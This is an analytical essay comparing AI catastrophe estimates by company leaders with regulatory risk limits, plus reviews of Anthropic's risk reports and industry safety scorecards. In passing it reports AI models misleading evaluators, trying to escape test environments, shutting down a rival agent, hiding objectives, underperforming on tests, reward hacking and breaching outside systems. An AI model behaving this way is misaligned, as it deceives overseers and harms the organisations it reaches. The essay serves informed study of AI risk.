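HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the British regime for major accident hazards) extends the limit to other numbers of deaths by assuming a slope of −1. On that slope, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the limit is 1 in 50,000 per year for 500 deaths and 1 in 500,000 for 5,000. Some regulators have wanted a steeper slope. The NRC's advisers proposed counting each early death in a large accident as slightly more than one death. HSE, however, noted research that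 questioned this extra aversion to large accidents and preferred to use expected deaths. HSE also did not require companies to reduce purely societal risks, so the limit had less force than the graph suggests.

Extending the line to 8 billion deaths gives about 1 in 800 billion per year. No regulator designed the line for that purpose, and it would be a mistake to treat the result as precise. But the calculation shows how much a bar for AI depends on whether it starts from one person's risk or from the number of people who would die together.

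### Bars proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed one of the few explicit numbers. In December 2025 he asked developers to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, which he said was in line with nuclear reactor requirements. His figure is 100 times stricter than the NRC's guideline for large releases and 10,000 times stricter than its figure for core damage. A stricter limit makes sense because a reactor accident can't kill everyone, but his number can't be derived from the nuclear comparison alone.

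The table below shows where his proposal falls if loss of control means extinction. Expected deaths are the yearly probability multiplied by 8 billion people.

| Rule applied to extinction | Highest permitted chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
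| HSE limit for multiple deaths, extended | about 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

The top and bottom rows come from the same regulator but differ by a factor of 80 million. The top row is hard to defend as a bar for extinction, because it would accept a risk equivalent to 800,000 deaths a year. It is still useful as a generous upper limit, because a developer that fails it would also fail every stricter rule.

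Max Tegmark has instead proposed that developers calculate a quantity he calls the Compton constant. Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead work on the first atomic bomb, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of the explosion destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, later insisted that destroying the Earth this way had been impossible, which casts doubt on the story.

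Tegmark's constant is the probability that people lose control of a far more capable AI system. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled supervision as a contest between a weaker AI system and a stronger one, and considered chains in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. When the gap was large enough for the stronger system to win about ten in eleven ordinary contests, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in three other games.

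Real supervision is more complicated than these games, so the results do not give a reliable probability of losing control. Calculating the constant also does not settle how high a value is acceptable. One possible limit on the total risk is Compton's three in a million. Under Russell's yearly limit, that much risk would take 300 years to accumulate.

Koessler and colleagues propose a method for setting thresholds but do not set a number. A threshold might state that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Whoever sets this limit on marginal risk has to choose both amounts. They should first decide which scenarios count, then how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should matter, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. The paper recommends that companies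 start experimenting, but regards regulators as the most legitimate decision-makers.

Laws and official codes have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit too. In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by what a model can do instead of by a probability. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks signatories to define their own tiers of risk, justify which are acceptable and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. HSE also used 50 deaths, but attached a frequency. SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so a developer could not use the statute to work out whether a 1 in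 1,000 risk is too high.

Surveys are a better guide to public attitudes than to a specific level of acceptable risk. A poll published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 found that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on the issue, and "proven safe" is not a probability, but that majority is hard to reconcile with a bar that allows a risk of several per cent.

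In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues studied risk tolerance more directly by asking members of an Oregon civic group and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies. Participants tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but they mostly judged current risks too high. Regulators who infer acceptable risk from what people currently put up with may therefore set too loose a standard.

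### Making the bar depend on the gain

Economists tend to reject the idea of a limit that applies whatever the benefits. The clearest version for AI is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In his simplest model, society uses AI for some number of years and then stops. While it uses AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Another year is worth having while the extra consumption is worth more than the extra danger. Society should stop when

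g / δ = v(c)

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, at consumption level c. As people become richer, v rises, because another holiday matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more.

Jones sets v at 6 today, growth at 10% per year and the risk of extinction at 1% per year. Using AI is worthwhile at first, because 10 divided by 1 is more than 6, and society should stop when v reaches 10. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics, v increases by 0.1 each year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then, there is a 33% chance that humanity has gone extinct, and if it has survived, people are 55 times richer.

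The result is very different if extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster. Economists call the parameter for this relative risk aversion. If it is 2 instead of 1, which is also a standard assumption, society stops after about four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4.4% risk of extinction. On the same figures, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 in 7.

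This means society should not start unless δ is below g/v. With Jones's figures, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7% per year, roughly 170 times HSE's upper limit for the public. If AI added only 1 percentage point to growth, the bar would fall to 0.17%. A developer that wants a higher bar for acceptable risk therefore has to show a very large gain in growth, and no rich country has sustained growth of 10% for decades.

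Jones finds that people would accept much more risk of extinction if AI also cured diseases, because they would then be weighing lives against lives, and an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra consumption does. This is the strongest economic case for tolerating a high level of risk. But in the simple model, the level of danger is fixed and society can only continue or stop. If a few years of research could cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, waiting might be better than either. The model also treats humanity as one decision-maker, although the people who gain most from rapid growth would not be the only ones to die.

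### Whether a bar can work without measurements or consent

Supporters of fast development object that a strict bar ignores the harm of not building, and the general point is right. HSE notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lights, lifts and life-support machines, so a regulator that counted only the deaths would make people less safe.

HSE is nevertheless stricter about new exposure to risk than existing exposure. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million per year, a tenth of its general upper limit for the public. Refusing permission costs less than altering homes or factories that already exist. Nobody has yet built AI systems more capable than people, so the same reasoning favours a strict bar for them. The argument is weaker if, as Amodei fears, an authoritarian state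 would build them instead. Refusal would also delay medical benefits.

Consent is harder to account for in a numerical limit. Chauncy Starr, an engineer who pioneered the study of acceptable risk, estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. HSE tolerates only ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. Neither ratio shows that a low enough probability can replace consent. HSE accepts that society may reject a hazard through its democratic institutions even when experts consider the controls adequate, and that the agency should then consider a ban.

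The ministers who accepted the risk at Canvey Island answered to Parliament, and the people living there could vote. Most people exposed to an American developer's systems can't vote in American elections. An international agreement would give a bar more legitimacy, but without one, national regulators still have a better claim than the companies to set the bar.

The most serious practical objection is that nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened. Other regulators have not always produced a number when they faced this problem. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the chance of crew errors, and for evacuation equipment it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI system that works against its overseers is more like a saboteur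 than a worn-out valve, because it may look for the weak points in its safeguards. Any estimate that assumes independent, random failures would therefore be too low.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold indirectly. A company chooses an acceptable risk, maps the ways a system could cause harm, and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without better safeguards. It then tests for that capability, which is easier to measure than risk. This helps, but the step from capability to risk still depends on judgement. The main advantage may be that the company makes that judgement before it has a finished model and a launch date.

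A company can also game a bar by producing a low risk estimate, as the same paper warns. Leaving the bar undefined doesn't solve this, because the company can then call whatever risk it has reached acceptable. The FAA's rules suggest a partial remedy. Manufacturers have to justify their assumptions and data, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A calculation of 1 in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Similarly, if an AI developer's models have already evaded controls in small ways, a regulator should not accept a calculation that they will almost never evade them.

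The estimates also don't have to be precise for every purpose. A rough estimate of several per cent, like those some company leaders have given, is enough to show that a system exceeds even HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If an estimate of 5% were a hundred times too high, the true risk would still be five times the limit, assuming all of it fell in one year. But to certify that a system's yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million, a developer would need evidence that nobody now has.

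## Comparing AI company leaders' catastrophe estimates with that bar

The most quoted estimates of catastrophe come from the heads of the companies, who gave them on podcasts and conference stages, usually in loose terms. Comparing one with a yearly limit such as HSE's 1 in 10,000 requires first working out what the estimate covered.

### The numbers and where they come from

Dario Amodei has offered figures more often than his rivals. On a podcast in October 2023, he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. At an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In June 2026 he again gave 10% to 25%, for the collapse of civilisation, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary of a long interview, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include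 human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same range for Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. These similar figures refer to different outcomes, since a collapse can leave survivors and things can go very badly without one.

Amodei has since become reluctant to give a figure. On 12 September 2026, Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him how likely AI was to kill everyone. Amodei answered that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because it was an easy way to express some chance of things going wrong, though "it's not all that high" (quoted in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*).

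Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told the Abundance Summit in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending humanity. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has tended to describe the risk without giving a number. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025 that giving a number would imply a precision nobody has, but that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

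After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that his estimate covers the next decade.

Anthropic's S-1, the filing for its share sale, became public on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, against 38 of more than 250 in the filing by Musk's SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length proves little, since companies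 selling shares commonly list every danger they can think of. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi criticizes Anthropic for mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treating most alignment problems as prosaic, and playing the danger down.

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This admission deserves some weight because a company has little commercial reason to volunteer that its measurements may be getting worse. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

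### What a number has to specify

HSE's limit concerns a person's chance of being killed, so only the part of Amodei's 25% in which people die is relevant to it. If only a fifth of his bad outcomes were extinction, he would be giving a 5% chance of extinction, and the remaining 20% would cover outcomes such as lasting dictatorship or a partial collapse. He has not published such a breakdown with the figure.

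Most leaders don't give a period for their estimates, and when someone does, it tends to change as others repeat it. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which in September 2026 meant three or four years. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes that post but also paraphrases it as "within the next decade", which means ten years. A 10% risk is about 2.6% a year over four years and 1.0% a year over ten.

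The leaders also appear to be talking about AI as a whole, whereas a licence or a job offer concerns one company. If five developers shared a field-wide risk of 25% over ten years equally, each would contribute about 0.57% a year, still 57 times HSE's limit. To meet the limit, Anthropic could account for no more than about 1/290 of the total risk. Amodei might say that Anthropic's share is negative, because he thinks the company lowers everyone else's risk, but an estimate for the whole field can't confirm or refute a claim about one company's effect.

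Finally, an estimate depends on what the speaker expects governments to do. Someone who gives 10% because they expect strict regulation by 2028 has a worse opinion of present practice than someone who gives 10% and expects no regulation. Amodei's September answer suggests that his old figures averaged over good and bad policies. If so, they understate the danger if nothing changes.

### Turning 25% into a yearly risk

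If the total probability over T years is P, and the risk is the same each year, the yearly risk p is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 25% chance of catastrophe over ten years leaves a 0.75 chance of getting through the decade. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through each year is the tenth root of 0.75, or 0.9716, so the yearly risk is about 2.8%. That is about 280 times the bar of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Dividing 25% by ten would give 2.5%, which is slightly too low because a catastrophe can happen only once.

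The table shows how many times each estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year, depending on the period. The 1% column is for comparison.

| Period over which the risk is spread | 1% in total | 10% in total | 25% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 years | 20 | 210 | 560 |
| 10 years | 10 | 105 | 280 |
| 20 years | 5 | 53 | 140 |
| 50 years | 2 | 21 | 57 |
| 100 years | 1 | 11 | 29 |

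Moving from a ten-year to a fifty-year period cuts the ratio by a factor of five, so the "280 times" figure is incomplete without its period. But no plausible period brings the larger estimates under the limit. Amodei's 25% would have to be spread over nearly 2,900 years to meet it.

Averaging also understates the risk in the worst years. If the whole 25% fell in the two years after somebody first built a system able to escape control, the risk in each of those years would be about 13%, more than 1,300 times the limit.

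Charles Jones's economic model sets a much looser bar, the loosest so far, allowing a risk of about 1.7% a year if AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year. Over ten years, the high end of Amodei's range (25%) exceeds that bar, and the low end (10%, or about 1.0% a year) meets it only if AI delivers that growth.

These ratios are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. A personal estimate of an unprecedented event is not a measurement, as The State of AI points out about Hubinger's. Leaders may also have reasons to overstate or understate the risk, since a high estimate can make a product sound powerful and a low one can reassure investors. Still, HSE's limit comes to about 0.1% over ten years, so the field would meet it only if a 25% estimate were about 250 times too high.

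### What Anthropic's risk reports conclude

The company's formal assessments use much calmer language. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Its ratings for individual releases also rose, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

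ITmedia attributes the higher rating to Mythos 5's behaviour during tests, where it misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. In one experiment, several Claude agents competed for resources and scores in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Anthropic's researchers had designed these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

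Anthropic supports its "low" estimate with a series of claims in its *Risk Report* (2026). It holds that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is low. It also considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and direct tests of their alignment. If such a misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

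These verbal judgements don't obviously imply a risk below 1 in 10,000. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a hidden misalignment that safeguards fail to stop is 5% × 40%, or 2%. The remaining steps to a catastrophe, such as the model being capable of causing one and trying to, would need a combined probability below 1 in 200 to meet the limit. That probability might well be low enough for today's models, but the word "low" doesn't establish it.

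Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Its models may have more hidden ability than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as it builds larger models. They may also recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. This last possibility matters because, as Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model that knows it is being tested could behave well only during the test, or could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release.

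METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the misalignment rating. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions in response to its comments. Zvi summed up METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. The review is useful outside support for the rating, but reviewers who rely on a company's own write-up can check its reasoning much better than its facts.

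The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and based on far better access. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

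A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined that speed-up directly. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the gain. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the study, concluded from reading it that Anthropic had already passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

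Outsiders can check only part of this. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate worry in a race, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

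### How "low" and 25% can both be true

The rating and the leaders' estimates cover different risks. Anthropic rated models it had already built, for one kind of failure, with its present safeguards in place. Amodei's estimate covered every developer's systems, including ones that don't exist yet, and included people misusing them as well as systems escaping control. Hubinger made the same distinction in September between today's models and later ones that improve themselves.

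The risk of catastrophe can be low now and still reach double digits overall. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 over the next six months and triples every six months after that. It stays below 0.1% in each of the first three periods, so an assessor could honestly call it low for a year and a half. After three and a half years, the accumulated risk has passed 10%. The tripling is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate. But anyone who believes both claims must expect the risk to rise steeply at some point, unless they think nearly all of it comes from other developers or from misuse.

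What a "low" rating implies about future risk depends on what Anthropic would do when its rating rises. If it would stop as soon as a model's risk was no longer low, its own models could add much to the total only if a rating was wrong. If it would carry on, the rating describes present risk but does not limit future risk. Amodei has said that the company would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, which is a much weaker commitment than stopping when a model fails to earn a "low" rating.

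Mistaken ratings are the bigger worry. The rating moved up a step in six months, and Anthropic expects that it may get worse at measuring alignment as its models get better at hiding things. The measurements are therefore likely to be least reliable when the double-digit estimates imply they will matter most. The "low" rating is consistent with those estimates, but it is less reassuring alongside them than on its own.

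### Reckless by his own lights, or candid

An engineer who opened a bridge she thought had a one in four chance of collapsing would lose her licence, even if the other bridge builders in town were worse. Critics apply the same reasoning to Amodei and Musk. They argue that a developer who thinks the danger is tiny may be mistaken, but one who gives a double-digit probability and continues is knowingly exposing everyone else to it. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, made a version of this argument to CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. He said that Anthropic wants investors to pay for the race even though it admits that its safety work may fall behind.

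Critics add that a person who sincerely held such an estimate would use his influence to ask governments to stop everyone, including him. Amodei does ask for binding rules. The principles for legislation in his November essay include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he calls a pause undesirable. Musk is harder to defend because he signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, then announced xAI that July.

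The other reading is based on the fact that the estimate covers the whole field. If Amodei thinks the risk is 25% with Anthropic in the race and 30% without it, he can consistently give the 25% estimate and continue, because by his own estimate Anthropic's participation lowers the risk. According to Huxiu, he said in the June interview that everything Anthropic does is meant to reduce the risk, though it cannot reduce it to zero. Whether the company does reduce the risk is a separate question, which depends on what its presence changes.

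On this reading, stating the number serves the public. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people must face the situation "squarely and without illusions" while avoiding what he called doomerism, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. If the public treats a stated 25% as an admission of wrongdoing, other executives will learn to say nothing, and they may be doing so already. Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers use sensible-sounding phrases with the press and then express fear in private. He named no one, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

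The bridge comparison is strongest as a criticism of the industry as a whole. If the leaders' own estimates are right, the risk from frontier AI development is many times HSE's limit. The estimates don't show that any one leader is making things worse, because none of them has published an estimate of the risk if his company stopped. A leader who estimates the total risk should be expected to estimate this too, with reasons. Until Amodei does, his claim that he lowers the risk is that of an interested party, and his candour about the total risk is not evidence for it.

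### Amodei's reply about the dice

Amodei now rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster. He told Cooper in September that a 10% chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", and that it was more illuminating to think of a fork, where the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. In his November 2026 essay, he called the image of "grim cosmic dice" fundamentally the wrong way to look at the matter. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. The risks can never be exactly zero, he wrote, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

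He is right that the risk isn't fixed. A reactor's chance of melting down also depends on its design and operators, but regulators still ask for the probability given the design and operators it actually has. Splitting the estimate into paths still leaves an overall risk, which depends on how likely each path is. If the risk is 1% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one, an overall risk of 10% implies about a 31% chance of taking the wrong path. Someone who gives only the "very low" risk on the right path leaves out the chance of taking the wrong one, which people outside the company can't control.

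Much of it is also outside Amodei's control. He said in the same interview that taking the right path requires the industry, and to some extent the world, to work together. He also said that going too slowly would make the risk very high, because the wrong people would then be in charge of the technology. A good outcome therefore depends on several governments and rival companies choosing well and moving neither too fast nor too slowly. To people with no say in those choices, the outcome looks much like chance.

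"Very small" also needs a number. The total risk over ten years would have to be below about 0.1% to meet HSE's upper limit, and below 1 in 10 million to meet Stuart Russell's proposed limit. A right path with a 1% risk over a decade would be much safer than one with a 25% risk, but the risk would still be about ten times HSE's upper limit.

His change of language does not show that he has become more optimistic, because the old range covered both good and bad choices and the new claim covers only good ones. He could believe the risk is very small on the right path and still put the risk on the industry's current path where he did in 2025.

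## Ranking developers against each other

Nobody can check whether the risk Amodei calls "very small" is 1% or 1 in 10 million, but people can compare what developers publish. Several organisations do this and score the developers. These scores are the main outside evidence that some frontier developers are safer than others.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition in July 2026, and its home page listed no newer one on 2 December. Staff choose the indicators, 37 in this edition, and sort them into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They then compile a file on each company from its own documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey.

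The seven experts read these files and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how much the indicators within a domain should count. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains equally to get an overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed.

The experts grade against written scales. For safety frameworks, a C means a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F means no credible framework. If they graded on a curve, the best company would get an A, but no company got an A in any domain.

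| Company | Overall score and grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | not graded | F |

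The overall letter grades are rounded down. A B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, a difference far too small to show that it is the safer company.

### First overall, and unprepared for catastrophe

The existential safety grade covers a company's published strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research and its help for outside researchers.

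The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". These three scored higher than the rest only because they had done more research and supported outside researchers more. A D+ is therefore partial credit for useful work by a company that still lacks such a strategy. One reviewer made both a relative and an absolute judgement in calling Anthropic's approach to reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

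Anthropic's overall rank depends very little on its existential safety grade. With an F there, its overall score would have fallen to about 2.4 and it would still have come first. Most of its lead over OpenAI comes from governance, where it got a B to OpenAI's C, and current harms, where it got a B- to OpenAI's C. Those are good reasons to prefer Anthropic for some purposes, but the two companies have the same grade for existential safety, which matters most to someone concerned mainly with extinction.

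Equal weighting also means that an easy improvement can raise a company's overall score as much as a hard one. Going from a D to a B for information sharing would add 0.33 points, and so would going from a D+ to a B+ for existential safety, which might require solving problems that nobody in the field has solved.

### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only what companies write in their safety frameworks. In July 2025 it used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% if it carries out the measure in an exemplary way. Anthropic scored highest at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. SaferAI rated risk management as weak or very weak at all 12 companies it assessed.

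Several scorecards put Anthropic first, but this supports the index less than it seems to, because the scorecards are partly based on the same documents and questions. The institute took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the underlying evidence, although the institute's own experts did the grading. The existential safety domain also draws on AI Lab Watch, a tracker of developers' safety work by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman.

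They also differ on particular topics. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Anthropic 14% on planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek scored zero. The index's existential safety domain covers a similar subject, and Anthropic ranked above Google DeepMind there a year later.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies on 42 practices from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* and found that none met more than 82% of them. The later top score of 35% on a different list doesn't show that the best developer became less safe, because the two lists have different requirements and neither measures risk.

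Another approach is to list what the policies contain without scoring them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development plans. Four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Such a count is easy to verify, but a company can weaken its conditions considerably and still be counted.

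Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests models rather than reading policies. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and two Claude models in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did it in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

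Google came first on another benchmark, which measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time. The benchmarks tested different Google models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the ranking depends on which model and which failure the tester picks. It is harder for a company to improve results like these by writing a better policy, but they describe only how models behave in tests.

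### The ranking and the 2026 break-ins

In 2026 companies disclosed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each reached outside systems without authorisation. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases, including the July attack on Hugging Face, involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026) that these agents got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments.

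The reviewers could not take these break-ins into account because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Some had already happened by then. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dated Anthropic's misconfigured tests back to April, but the company did not disclose the breaches until the end of July. The index's indicator for major safety incidents covers only publicly reported ones.

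The four companies hold the top four places on the index, so a high rank did not mean that a company could keep its models confined. OpenAI had the strongest result for risk assessment because of its broad range of evaluations and its outside testing, but within weeks its agents carried out the best-known of the attacks.

That doesn't show that the ranking is upside down. The leading companies have the most capable models and probably run the most agents, so more can go wrong. Suppose a careful developer averages one break-in per 10,000 test runs and does 100,000 runs, while a careless one averages one per 1,000 and does 1,000 runs. The careful developer will have ten break-ins on average and the careless one will have one, even though each of the careless developer's runs is ten times as likely to cause a break-in. Ten break-ins are still worse than one for the organisations that get hacked.

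A company also has to notice a break-in before it can disclose it, and OpenAI at first failed to notice. A lower-ranked company with poorer monitoring could have a clean record only because it failed to detect incidents. Some lower-ranked companies do not have clean records. The index's reviewers mention an earlier case at Alibaba Cloud, which ranked sixth, in which an agent acted without permission, though they thought the company handled it properly.

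The incidents are much better evidence for the absolute verdict than for the ranking. If none of the four highest-ranked developers could reliably confine the models it had in 2026, it is hard to believe any of them is ready for much more capable ones. The incidents could also support a better ranking if outsiders knew how quickly each company noticed them, how much it disclosed, and what it changed or paused afterwards.

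### How a ranking can mislead

Companies gain marks by publishing information. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely keeps quiet about them. It can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives reason to worry about that assumption, finding that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

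The five companies that answered the institute's 2026 survey took the first five places, ahead of the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's score, because it lets the company add favourable evidence and is itself one of the indicators. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and it is right that some of the indicators fit a closed service better. But a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to test it more before release and publish the results.

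Scorecards are weakest on what happens inside companies. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it reported that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers could criticise OpenAI for this because it had disclosed it. Companies that disclosed nothing may have done the same or worse. The institute gave OpenAI good advice when it recommended assessing the risks of internal use before that use begins, but the advice came too late, in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face.

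Rankings go out of date quickly. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. By early December 2026, the evidence behind the July grades was six months old and predated the leading developers' newest models.

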